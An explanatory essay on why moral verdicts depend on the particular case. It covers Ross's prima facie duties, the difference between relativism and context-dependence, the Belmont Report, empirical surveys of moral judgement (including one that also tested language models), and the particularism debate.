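# Why "Ethical" and "Unethical" Depend on the Case, and How to Judge Particular Cases

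## What does it mean to call an action ethical or unethical?

Ethics is the study of how people ought to live and act, and of what makes an action right or wrong. In everyday speech, "ethical" means much the same as "morally right" or "morally acceptable", and "unethical" much the same as "morally wrong". People apply these words to single actions, such as a particular doctor's decision to hide a diagnosis, and to whole categories of action, such as deceiving research subjects or withholding a vaccine. A blanket verdict is a judgement on a whole category, whatever the circumstances.

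Moral philosophers have mostly been wary of blanket verdicts on familiar categories of action such as lying. Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may ever lie, is the main exception. W. D. Ross (1930) believed, in *The Right and the Good*, that almost all moralists except Kant think it is sometimes right to lie or break a promise, and LaFollette (1991) reported much the same agreement in *The Truth in Ethical Relativism*. A rule such as "Don't lie" leads to terrible results in some situations if people follow it without exception, so most ethicists treat it as shorthand for a rule such as "Don't lie, other things being equal". Explaining how lying can be wrong in general but right on some occasions requires a few distinctions that everyday talk blurs.

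### Kinds of action and particular acts

Lying is a kind of action, and a lie someone told at four o'clock last Tuesday is a particular act of that kind. The philosopher Joseph G. Moore (2006) pointed out that a player may knock over an opponent on the football field, but a candidate may not do so in a presidential debate. Knocking over an opponent is therefore neither ethical nor unethical in general, though each particular case can be judged. Chappell (2007), in *Context and Relativism*, compared general moral claims of this sort to "cats are tabby". Some cats are tabby and some are not, and the sentence doesn't specify which cats the speaker means.

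A particular act also belongs to many kinds at once. The football tackle is an act of knocking someone down and also an act of playing by rules that both sides accepted. Anyone who judges it by only one of those descriptions ignores the other.

Kinds of action also vary in breadth. "Lying" is broad, "lying to a patient" is narrower, and "lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding" is narrower still. Each added detail excludes some acts and leaves less room for the verdict to vary. Moore treats a kind as equivalent to a particular act once the description includes every circumstance that matters morally. Someone judging an act before it happens has only a description of it, so the judgement can be only as good as the detail included.

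### Reasons and verdicts

Suppose Anna has promised to meet a friend for coffee. On the way she comes upon an accident with several victims. She has taken a first-aid course and can keep them alive until the paramedics arrive, but if she stops she will break her promise. This version of the case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). Ross imagined a promise to meet a friend for "some trivial purpose" and a serious accident that the promiser could prevent or relieve.

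Nearly everyone agrees that Anna should stop. Ross used the idea of a prima facie duty to explain how this can be so if breaking promises is wrong. An act is a prima facie duty if some fact about it, such as that it keeps a promise, would make it the person's actual duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. Ross listed several sources of such duties: promises one has made (including an implicit promise not to lie), wrongs one has done and must repair, services one has received, the just distribution of happiness, the good one could do for others, improving one's own character and mind, and avoiding harm to others. He did not claim the list was complete.

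To find Anna's actual duty, we list every way in which each act open to her is prima facie right or prima facie wrong, then judge the balance. Stopping would break her promise to her friend, but it would save lives, which is a much greater good than keeping the promise would achieve. Ross judged that relieving the victims in such a case is "more of a duty", so Anna ought to stop.

He apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty", with reason. It suggests a special sort of duty, when he meant something that only bears on what one's duty is. It also suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas Anna's promise is a plain fact about her situation and remains one after she has decided. Later philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) records, speak instead of a "pro tanto" reason or, in Jonathan Dancy's term,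 a contributory reason: a consideration that counts for or against an act but that other considerations can outweigh. What one ought to do once every reason in the case has had its weight is the overall verdict. (Dancy goes further than Ross and holds that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count for nothing, or against, in another, a position that goes by the name of holism about reasons.)

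A reason still counts when other reasons outweigh it. Ross observed that when we rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress, we feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and recognise that we must somehow make it up to the person we let down. We could not describe Anna's position using only the words "ethical" and "unethical" for promise-breaking, because she did the right thing and still owes her friend an apology.

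Ross compared this with gravitation. Gravity makes each body tend to move towards another, but a body's actual path depends on all the forces acting on it. Likewise, breaking a promise always tends to be wrong, but whether a particular act of breaking one is wrong depends on the whole nature of the act. An isosceles triangle, by contrast, has two equal angles whatever its size, because no other feature of a triangle can counteract this. Acts can have some features that tend to make them right and others that tend to make them wrong, so Ross concluded that no act is ever actually right merely because it fits some general description.

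Ross gave only rough priorities for weighing reasons against each other. The duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to do them good. A promise normally comes before a kindness to someone else, and a slightly better result elsewhere does not cancel it. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another, he thought it far from obvious that one should break it. Beyond these priorities he had no formula. The American political philosopher John Rawls complained in 1971 that a view of this sort is "but half a conception", because rational discussion runs out where the principles conflict. Ross had already answered that anyone who recognises more than one good thing, such as knowledge and pleasure, must also compare them without a formula. Many of his rivals therefore share the difficulty, but it remains. Ross accepted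 that a conclusion about one's duty on a particular occasion is only ever a considered opinion.

The weighing has to include reasons that don't sound moral at all. In *Public Moral Discourse*, an essay on government ethics commissions, the philosopher Dan Brock imagined a promise to meet a friend at 3 p.m. that unexpectedly conflicts with something the promiser must do to avoid a very large financial loss. The moral question is whether one must keep the promise despite the loss, so any answer has to consider the money. People often speak of "the ethical side" of a decision as though cost and practicality were separate sides. That makes sense for contributory reasons, but an overall verdict already takes the cost into account.

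### Dependence on the case and relativism

Right and wrong are relative in the limited sense that whether a kind of action is right depends on the circumstances. Anna may break her promise, but a man with no accident in front of him may not break his. Moral relativism is a different claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026) defines its main form as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgements is not absolute but relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of people. On that view, "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but it is not true or false absolutely.

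The difference between relativism and the view that verdicts depend on the case appears when two people judge the same act. Two bystanders watch Anna kneel beside the victims. One thinks she is right to stop, and the other thinks she should have gone to meet her friend. If only the second believes that a doctor is already there, they disagree about the facts and may share every moral value. But suppose they agree on every detail. A relativist can say that both are correct, each by the standards of his own group. Someone who holds only that verdicts depend on the case need not accept this, because both bystanders are judging the same case. Unless the moral concepts are too vague to settle it, at least one of them is mistaken. Chappell makes the same point about lying, saying that some lies are permissible and others are not, but no single lie is both right and wrong. Björnsson's *Contextualism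 in Ethics* (2019) likewise distinguishes an act whose moral status depends on its context from a judgement whose truth depends on the standards of the person making it.

A person can therefore accept every exception to "lying is wrong" without becoming a relativist. None of this refutes relativism, which has serious defenders, including Gilbert Harman and David Wong.

Being uncertain about which act is right also doesn't imply relativism. Ross thought that anyone who acts where duties conflict takes "a moral risk", and a person can risk being wrong only if there is something to be wrong about. He also distinguished being wrong from being blameworthy. Someone who acts on the best available evidence and later learns that another act would have been right can accept that the other act was right and still say that nobody should blame her.

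### Two jobs for a principle

People may use moral principles, such as "keep your promises" and "produce as much happiness as possible", to explain why certain acts are right or wrong, or to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls principles used for explanation "standards" and those used for guidance "guides", and illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may fully explain what counts as success there, but it is close to useless as advice because nobody knows yet whether today's price is low. "Keep a diversified portfolio" is much better advice, though it does not explain what success consists in.

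Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or well-being, usually treat their principle only as a standard. Most of them agree with John Stuart Mill that individuals should seldom use it to make decisions, and recommend the ordinary maxims of common-sense morality as rules of thumb. Kant wanted a single principle to serve as both standard and guide: act only on a maxim that you could will as a universal law. Ross's list partly serves both purposes. It explains why a promise or an injury counts, and it reminds a person in Anna's position what to look for, but nobody can deduce the overall verdict from it. It can still be a useful guide, even though applying it takes judgement.

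A case in which lying is right shows that "lying is wrong" is incomplete as an explanation. It may still be the best rule for a tired person with a motive to deceive.

### Four questions behind one word

When a newspaper reports that a study was "unethical", it may mean that the researchers acted wrongly, broke the law or breached their profession's code of conduct, or that an ethics committee refused to approve the study. A reader can check the last three in the statute book, the code or the committee's files. Deciding whether the researchers acted wrongly requires an overall judgement, and the other three are at most reasons that count towards it. Ross held that even the duty to obey the law is prima facie, meaning that other duties can outweigh it. He traced it to gratitude, an implicit promise and the general good that laws do.

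An ethics committee, officially called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews a study's protocol before the study starts. The protocol is the written plan of who takes part, what the researchers will do to them and tell them, what the comparison is, and when the study stops. Review boards were a central recommendation of an American national commission that, Brock recounts, was created largely because of well-publicised abuses of research subjects. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) sets out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of making their own decisions, and to protect those who are less able to; informed consent comes under this principle. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, and to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens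 of research and who gains from it, and so governs the choice of subjects.

Earlier codes, beginning with the one that came out of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors, consisted of rules. The Belmont commission stated broad principles instead because it found that such rules often fail to cover complex situations, sometimes conflict, and are frequently hard to interpret. It did not expect its principles to end every dispute either. A committee cannot settle a moral question by voting. Brock remarks how odd it would be for a commission to announce, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. A majority can decide the policy, but whether the policy is just depends on the quality of the arguments.

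The Harvard Law School Project on Disability's *Belmont Report Plain Language Summary* (2026) says that researchers must always follow all three principles. That is fair, but following them does not always yield one answer. The commissioners gave the example of prisoners. Respect for persons seems to require that researchers let prisoners volunteer like anyone else. But prison conditions can pressure them into volunteering for research they would otherwise refuse, so respect also seems to require protecting them. The commissioners thought that in most hard cases, respecting persons means balancing competing claims that arise from the principle of respect itself.

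## Why can the same kind of action be right in one case and wrong in another?

People who argue against a blanket verdict usually start with a counterexample, such as a lie that saves a life. A counterexample shows that the verdict fails, but a verdict can fail for different reasons, and each reason suggests a different question to ask about the next case. Six reasons are common, and several can apply to a single case.

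### What the description leaves out

Kant's universal-law test applies to a person's maxim, the policy she acts on, which has roughly the form "I will do this, in these circumstances, for this purpose". In a 1797 essay, Kant considered a man whose friend is hiding in his house when a would-be murderer comes to the door and asks where the friend is. Kant concluded that the man may not lie.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Kant never thought of describing such a lie as anything more specific than a lie. She argued that his test is useless until someone stipulates which descriptions of an action are relevant. If the man's maxim is "I will lie whenever it helps me", he cannot will it as a universal law, because nobody would believe anybody and lies would stop working. If his maxim is "I will lie to a murderer to stop him finding his victim",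 this problem largely disappears. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that this lie would work even if everyone told it, because the murderer assumes that the person at the door doesn't know what he is planning.

Adding too much detail to a maxim can make the test permit lies that are plainly wrong, just as including too little can make it rule out lies that seem right. A cheat could adopt the maxim "I will lie to men in green coats on the third of March", and everyone could follow it without damaging anybody's trust. Kantians can reply that a maxim has to be the policy a person really acts on, and the cheat would have lied just as readily to a man in a blue coat. That reply deals with artificial descriptions, but not with sincere ones that omit something important. For example, a man who sells a car with failing brakes may honestly think of himself as getting rid of an old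 car.

"Cutting a stranger open with a knife" describes what both a surgeon and a mugger do. To find out whether a detail matters morally, we can change it, keep everything else the same and ask whether our verdict changes. The patient's consent makes a great difference, while the colour of the surgeon's gown makes none. This method is useful, but it can't supply a list of relevant details in advance, because using it already requires moral judgements about the two versions.

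### Reasons that conflict

Even a full description may contain reasons both for and against an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls a principle absolute if it condemns every act of a certain kind overall, whatever can be said for the act, and contributory if, like Ross's, it gives only one reason among others.

Absolute principles don't allow for a conflict like Anna's, in which she could save the accident victims only by breaking her promise to meet a friend. If all promise-breaking is wrong and all life-saving is right, then stopping is both wrong and right, so one of the principles must be false. Once Anna knew which one was false, she would have nothing left to weigh. An absolutist can avoid the contradiction by accepting only one principle, or by wording several so that they never conflict, but must then explain why Anna still owes her friend an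 apology.

Contributory principles fit Anna's case better, but they don't settle how much each reason weighs. That depends on the particular harm and the particular promise, so no fixed ranking gives the right answer in every case. If preventing harm always came before keeping promises, Anna would have to miss her coffee to put a plaster on a stranger's blister. If keeping promises always came first, she would have to leave the victims to die. A stranger's sprained ankle might justify missing coffee, but probably not breaking a promise to drive her friend to hospital for an operation.

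### Reasons that lose their force or reverse

Anna's promise still counts as a reason, even though the accident outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of holism about reasons, argues that a reason can also stop counting altogether. In an example from *Moral Reasons* (1993), you borrow a book from someone and then discover that he stole it from the library. Normally, borrowing a book from someone gives you a reason to return it to him. Dancy thinks that in this case you have no reason at all to return it to him, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one to take it to the library.

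We can usually tell whether a reason is outweighed or absent by imagining that nothing opposes it. If paramedics reach the victims before Anna does, she must go and meet her friend, because the accident was her only excuse for not going. If the library closes for good, you still have no reason to return the stolen book to the thief.

Some lies are like Anna's broken promise, and others are more like the borrowed book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions games in which deception is part of the fun. When a poker player bluffs, the deception doesn't count against the bluff at all. The lie to the murderer at the door is harder to classify. Perhaps the deception counts against it but the friend's life outweighs the deception, or perhaps a murderer has no claim to the truth and there is nothing to outweigh. Two people can agree that the man should lie and still disagree about which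 explanation is right.

The same fact can also count for something in one case and against it in another. *Moral Particularism* gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Reasons for action can reverse too. The illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Particularists, who think that sound moral judgement does not rest on moral principles, see no reason why moral reasons should work differently from other reasons.

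Holists distinguish a reason from the background conditions that affect it. The encyclopedia illustrates most of their terms with a funny remark, whose humour is often a reason to make it. An enabler is a condition that must hold for a feature to count as a reason. The remark's humour is a reason to make it only if the audience will appreciate the joke, but the receptive audience isn't itself a second reason. A disabler (the encyclopedia's word is "defeater") stops a feature from counting as a reason. If the remark would be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all to make it, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. An intensifier strengthens a reason, as when the mood is too sombre and a joke would break it. An attenuator weakens one, as when half the people present have already heard the joke.

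Promises work in much the same way. A promise counts only if it is freely given, so one that a robber extracts at gunpoint arguably gives the victim no reason to keep it. Anna has a stronger reason to keep her promise if her friend has travelled for three hours to see her than if the friend was going to spend the afternoon in the café anyway.

Atomists, who think that a genuine reason counts the same way wherever it occurs, reply that Dancy has described the reason incompletely. On their view, your full reason for returning a book is "I borrowed it from him and he is entitled to have it back". That reason always counts in favor of returning the book, and it is absent when the lender stole it. The encyclopedia describes a worry about this reply. If a reason has to include every condition that affects it, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it becomes doubtful whether people act for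 reasons at all, since hardly anyone has so much in mind when acting.

In practice, both sides would return the book to the library, and both need to know whether the lender owned it. The dispute matters more for whether there are moral principles, although generalists, who think that sound moral judgement rests on principles, deny that holism refutes their view. Holism is only the claim that reasons can vary from case to case, so some considerations may still count the same way in every case that ever arises.

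### Amounts

Words such as "risk" and "harm" cover a wide range of amounts. Everyone who drives to the shops exposes pedestrians to some risk of death without asking them, but a drunk driver exposes them to a far larger one. A blanket verdict on imposing risks without consent would either forbid the sober trip or permit the drunk one.

It isn't always obvious which amount to look at. Suppose the fumes from a factory give each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal illness. Each person's risk is tiny, but the expected number of deaths is ten. Someone who judges by the strongest complaint that any one person could make may find the fumes acceptable, while someone who adds up the harms may not. They might argue over whether the risk is small before noticing that one means the risk to each person and the other means the total.

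Whether an action is right can also depend on how many people do it. A visitor who picks one flower in a public garden does almost no damage, but ten thousand visitors who each pick one could strip the garden of its flowers.

There is often no exact point at which an action becomes wrong, because the amounts that matter, such as the value of what is borrowed, vary continuously. It is usually fine to borrow a colleague's pen without asking and almost always wrong to borrow her car that way, but no particular price in between marks the change. The lack of an exact point is no reason to doubt either judgment.

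### What else the person could have done

Aristotle observed that nobody would throw cargo overboard in calm weather, but any sensible person would do it in a storm to save himself and the crew. The owners lose the same goods either way, but the captain can save both the cargo and the crew only in calm weather.

Whether an act is right can depend on what else the person could have done. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton imagined a building about to collapse on two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child and lose both his arms, or save both children and lose both his arms. Most people think he may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and that saving both would be admirable. Saving only one seems wrong, though, since he could have saved the other with no further sacrifice. Horton's puzzle is that these judgements seem to imply that a man who won't save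 both children ought to save neither, which is hard to believe. If there had been only one child in the building, saving that child would be heroic, although the bystander would sacrifice just as much and rescue just as many people as the man who saves only one of two.

Whether an act was wrong often depends on whether the person had an alternative. A philosopher can stipulate in an example that there was none, but in real life people overlook options or lose them through their own choices. A man who gambles away his wages and then steals food for his children may have no alternative on the evening of the theft, but he had one that morning. Stealing may be the best thing left for him to do, though he is still at fault for putting himself in that position.

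### What the person knew and intended

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who has to choose between three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of the other two, B and C, will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Suppose we value a full cure at 10, partial relief at 8 and death at −1,000. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495, compared with a certain 8 for drug A. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the others is better. A colleague who knew from the laboratory report that B was the cure should prescribe B to the same patient.

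The doctor has to decide what to prescribe using only her evidence, even if we follow the philosophers who call prescribing the cure the right act and prescribing A only the reasonable one. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it is the person's own fault, for example if the doctor should have read a laboratory report that was lying unopened on her desk.

Intention sometimes determines what kind of action a person has performed. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake hasn't lied. Intention can also vary independently of the result, and psychologists use this in experiments. *Moral Scenarios Manipulating the Intention to Harm, the Outcome of the Action* (Samson and Leloup, 2018) provides 64 short scenarios covering every combination: no harm intended or done, accidental harm, failed attempts to harm, and harm both intended and done. A nurse might inject a patient with poison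 because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial, while a second nurse knowingly injects the same poison. A third might inject salt water, believing it is poison. Most people would condemn the third nurse and pity the first, even though the first caused a death and the third harmed nobody.

Philosophers disagree about whether intention affects what a person may do or only what we should think of the person. Ross thought that motive affects how good an action is but not whether it is right. On his view, Anna is right to stop at the accident even if she stops only because someone is filming. The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic moral theology, gives intention a larger role. Under this doctrine, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it might shorten his life, but may not give the same dose in order to shorten it. Critics reply that if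 the pain justifies the dose, it would be strange to tell a doctor with the wrong aim to leave the patient in agony.

### Do people judge this way?

Morlat, Chartouny and colleagues (2025), in *Morality Is Contextual*, tested whether people judge the same action differently in different circumstances. They chose six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and joining an illegal protest. They wrote 50 short scenarios for each, partly with the language model GPT-4. They divided 101 people, most of them French or Spanish, into six groups, each of which judged 50 of the 300 scenarios as "blame", "neutral" or "support".

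In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger near his barn at night. About 59% of the judges supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. The 101 people were split into six groups, so only about 17 judged each scenario, and the percentages match ten, four and three people out of 17. If two of the farmer's supporters had answered differently, fewer than half of the judges would have supported him.

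Morlat and colleagues also grouped the scenarios for each action by the pattern of answers, and no action produced a uniform response. The killings to protect fell into five groups, and the euthanasia cases into four. Euthanasia scenarios that mentioned the patient's explicit consent tended to be in a group that people supported. Among the thefts, a father who steals food for his starving children was in the same group as a soldier who takes enemy rations to feed his platoon. The researchers tuned the sorting on simulated samples of 1,000 answers, but each scenario had only 17 real answers, so chance probably created some of the groups. Chance is less likely to explain the widest gaps, such as when 40% of the judges considered one scenario immoral and 80% considered another scenario of the same action immoral.

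The researchers deliberately picked ambiguous situations, so verdicts vary more in the survey than they do across ordinary cases. The three possible answers also give no good option to someone who thinks the farmer acted wrongly but cannot bring himself to blame a frightened man. And because the scenarios differ in many details at once, it is hard to tell which detail made people answer differently.

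Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 132 people 20 dilemmas, each with a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it, and changed one detail at a time. In one, a criminal gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. A second version replaces the hostages with "your family". A third adds a recording of their terrified screams. A fourth adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so nobody could compare versions and adjust their answers to look consistent.

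People who read the plain versions chose to break the rule 56.8% of the time. That share rose by 12.2 percentage points when the person affected was family or someone else close, by 10.5 points when the text described the suffering vividly, and by 8.3 points when it spelled out the benefits. All three increases are statistically significant. But their margins of error overlap heavily (the one for family runs from 5 to 19 points), so the survey is too small to establish that family ties matter more to people than benefits do. People's choices changed least when the case was already clear, as with obvious wrongdoing, or when kinship did not override a professional duty.

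Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 language models on a larger set of dilemmas. Nearly all of the models also shifted towards breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The benefits had the strongest effect on most of the models.

Both surveys have narrow samples, and 86% of Sauter and Schirmer's respondents were culturally European. Their instructions also told people to follow their first intuition, which may favour family and vivid suffering over consequences that take longer to think through. Respondents also chose between options such as "I kill the leader" and "I refuse to kill the leader". Someone may admit they would kill to save their family and still believe it would be wrong.

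The larger difficulty is that a survey can show that people's verdicts change from case to case, but not that any particular change is justified. Support from 10 of 17 people does not make the farmer right. People's answers also change with differences in wording that make no moral difference, so we need an argument about each detail before we can say that it should affect their verdicts.

The added benefits are the easiest to defend. If killing the leader would prevent further crimes, that is one more reason to do it. The screams are harder to defend, because kidnapped people are terrified whether or not anyone mentions it, so the vivid version tells a careful reader little new. It may have helped people appreciate a terror they had underrated, or it may have led them to overrate it, and the percentages would look the same either way.

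The family version is the most contentious. Most people think a mother should do more for her own children than for a stranger's, and a holist could say that kinship strengthens her reason to rescue them. But the gang leader is the one who would die, and an impartial critic will ask why his claim not to be killed should be weaker because the hostages are her children.

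## If so much depends on the case, are there any moral principles left?

A critic who thinks that the gang leader's claim to life cannot depend on whose children are in danger is appealing to the principle that everyone's life counts the same, whoever would gain by ending it. Generalists think that sound moral judgement rests on principles like this one, and particularists deny it. Jonathan Dancy is the leading particularist. Others are David McNaughton, who called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", and John McDowell, who doesn't usually use the label. Their main opponents are Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge, Pekka Väyrynen and Brad Hooker. Particularists agree with generalists that some acts are right and others wrong, and that people can often tell which.

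Particularists can also accept many general statements about morality, including rules of thumb that summarise how past cases turned out. As Väyrynen explains in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, a principle in the disputed sense must also apply to cases that have never happened, help to explain why acts are right or wrong, and be informative. Both sides accept, for example, that any act exactly like Anna's in every non-moral respect, including its circumstances, would also be right. But this explains very little, since a complete description of her act would include irrelevant details such as the colour of the crashed cars.

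Ross rejected only principles that claim to settle whether an act is right or wrong overall. Dancy also rejects contributory principles, which say that a feature always counts for or against an act. Particularists once often argued that there are no true moral principles, but many now make the weaker claim that morality doesn't depend on them, even if a few happen to be true. Generalists therefore can't refute particularism by producing one true principle, and finding exceptions to "lying is wrong" isn't enough to establish it.

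### Dancy's argument from holism

Dancy's main argument starts from holism about reasons and has four steps:

1. Any feature that is a reason for one act could be no reason, or a reason against, in other circumstances. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it.
2. A moral principle gives a feature the same force wherever it occurs, as in "having borrowed something from a person is always a reason to return it to him".
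3. So for every such principle, there is a possible case in which it gives the wrong answer.
4. Morality therefore does not depend on principles.

Atomists reject step 1. Many generalists accept it, at least for the sake of argument, but reject step 2, because a principle can include its own exceptions. Väyrynen gives the example of a principle that any promise gives the promiser a reason to keep it, unless the promise was obtained by deception or duress. This principle covers both the cases where a promise gives a reason and the cases where it doesn't, so it is consistent with holism.

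Richard Holton illustrates the point with his compost heap in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). Worms break down the rubbish, and they do best at a certain acidity. Adding something alkaline is therefore good for a heap that is too acidic and bad for one that is already too alkaline. Composting still has principles, because a gardener can work out the best conditions for the worms and derive principles that mention both the material and the state of the heap.

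Holton, himself a kind of particularist, concludes that holism isn't enough to support particularism without the further claim that the number of relevant considerations is infinite, so that no list of exceptions is ever complete. The promise principle already needs more exceptions, for promises that require something wrong and for promises from which the recipient has released the promiser. Particularists expect the list to go on for ever, while many generalists expect it to end, and neither side can prove its case by adding one more exception.

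Dancy also replies that even if some principle did match the right verdicts in every case, holism would make the match a "cosmic accident". We would have no reason to expect it or to think that morality depended on it, so it would be strange to put the search for principles at the centre of ethics.

Generalists answer that whether a principle is an accident depends on what makes things right or good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKeever and Ridge ask us to suppose that being good simply is being a pleasure without malice. A child's pleasure in a swing would then be good, but a sadist's pleasure in a scream would not. Holism would be true of pleasure, yet the principle "pleasure is good unless it is malicious" would be no accident, because it would follow from what goodness is. Similarly, the composting principles are no accident because the worms' needs explain them.

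This answer shows that holism is compatible with principles, so the argument from holism does not establish particularism by itself. It doesn't show that anything in morality plays the part of the worms. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, goes further and argues that holism is true but uninteresting because principles explain it best. Hooker doubts that we need to distinguish reasons from enablers and disablers, and adds that particularism wouldn't follow even if we did.

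### Berker's objection

Dancy thinks that reasons vary in a second way, in that no general formula determines how the reasons in a case combine into an overall verdict. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that a particularist who accepts both kinds of variation can no longer explain what a reason is.

We usually explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act. Berker considers several things a particularist could mean by that phrase. One is that a reason would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. We use this idea when we imagine that nothing opposes Anna's promise, to find out whether the promise still counts. But a holist can't make it a definition, because a feature that would settle the matter alone in one case would do so in every case. It would then have to be a reason in every case, which holists deny. Another possible meaning is that removing a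 reason would make the act less right. Holists can't accept this either, since removing one feature may change the force of the others.

The remaining answer is that a reason pushes the overall verdict in its own direction. This makes sense if reasons add up. Suppose a lie would save someone from embarrassment. We give the lie a weight of −3 and the kindness a weight of +5:

total = r₁ + r₂ = −3 + 5 = 2

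Without the lie the total would be 5, so the lie counts against the act. But suppose the reasons combined by a different formula, in which we square the first weight:

total = r₁² + r₂ = 9 + 5 = 14

The lie has now raised the total from 5 to 14, so it makes no sense to keep calling it a reason against the act. Berker points out that a vast number of possible formulas have this defect. A particularist who says that nobody can write down the true formula seems to have no grounds for confidence that it lacks the defect.

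Berker compares this with a physics in which the force between two bodies depends on every other body present, and no formula gives the total force. In such a physics, it would be unclear what anyone meant by the force of one body on another.

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that the formula can be well behaved even if nobody can state it. Suppose we add the weights in some cases, and in others count the reasons against twice before adding, and no rule determines which cases are which. Nobody could write down the whole formula, but a reason against an act would always lower the act's total. Lechler also thinks particularists need not know the whole formula and can rely on how reasons have worked in the cases they have considered.

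Dancy makes his own position harder to defend by saying that "reasons are like rats", because two that are supposedly on the same side may turn and fight each other. His example is an old joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler doubts that small portions are a drawback when the food is terrible, and offers a better example. You are choosing between a bar with live music and a bar without, and learn that the musicians are bad. Then you learn that they play folk music, which you dislike a little. That is another reason to stay away, but you mind bad playing less in folk music, so overall you are more willing to go. The folk music counts against the bar but also weakens the other reason against it, so neither reason counts in favor of going.

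Lechler's reply seems to rescue the particularists' notion of a reason, but it requires them to accept at least one general truth about morality, that a reason against an act never makes the act better except by affecting other reasons. They could avoid this by adopting Berker's own suggestion to stop talking about separate reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. But they would then lose Dancy's argument for particularism, because it is an argument about reasons.

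### Does good judgement need patterns?

Particularists often appeal to people of good judgement, who seem to recognise what to do without consulting principles. McDowell described such a person as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". Generalists point out that a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, so someone may also follow moral principles without being able to state them.

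McKeever and Ridge argue that the appeal to good judgement gives us a reason to believe in moral principles. Practically wise people can reliably judge a wide range of new cases. A wrong act is wrong because of its other features, so these people must be responding to the features that matter, including those that cancel or reverse a reason. A finite mind could not take account of infinitely many such features, so there must be a finite number of them, and they must work in regular ways that a full set of principles could describe. Practically wise people grasp that set at least implicitly.

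Mark Schroeder doubts both halves of this argument. People regularly gain knowledge in other areas without principles. Most of us, for example, recognise a friend's face without any finite list of rules about faces. He also thinks that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate how far practical wisdom reaches. If wise people are reliable only in the sorts of cases that people tend to meet, we can explain their success without exceptionless principles. Uri Leibowitz similarly treats moral wisdom as a skill that can fail in entirely new circumstances. Someone who is excellent at judging promises between friends may have no idea what to say about a promise to a person who has since lost all memory of it.

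These doubts weaken the argument for a complete set of exceptionless principles, but there is still good reason to think that moral cases follow patterns of some kind. If knowing how much an injury mattered in one case didn't help us judge how much an injury matters in the next, it would be hard to see how experience could improve anyone's judgement.

Particularists face a related problem. If any feature can be a reason in suitable circumstances, then lying and killing seem to be on a par with the colour of someone's shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge discuss this worry in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007). Dancy answers that some features are default reasons, which count unless something stops them. When pain is not bad, there must be an explanation, but when it is bad, nobody needs to explain what made it so. The colour of shoelaces matters only if something makes it matter, for instance if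 a kidnapped child has agreed to wear red ones as a signal.

### Principles that allow exceptions

An account that gives lying a default status is already close to a principle. Several philosophers take positions between Dancy's and the traditional search for exceptionless rules, using hedged principles that hold under normal conditions or "other things equal". But a principle such as "breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" is useless if it means only that breaking promises is wrong except when it isn't.

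Holton proposes adding the words "that's it". His example has this form:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no further fact and principle together override the ones in the argument. If the killing is in self-defence, line 3 is false and the argument fails, though line 2 is still true. A new argument that mentions self-defence and has its own "that's it" may then show that the killing is permissible.

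Holton calls his view principled particularism. He thinks that every true verdict is supported by some true principles, but that no finite set of principles supports all the true verdicts. He compares this with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, yet few people conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary.

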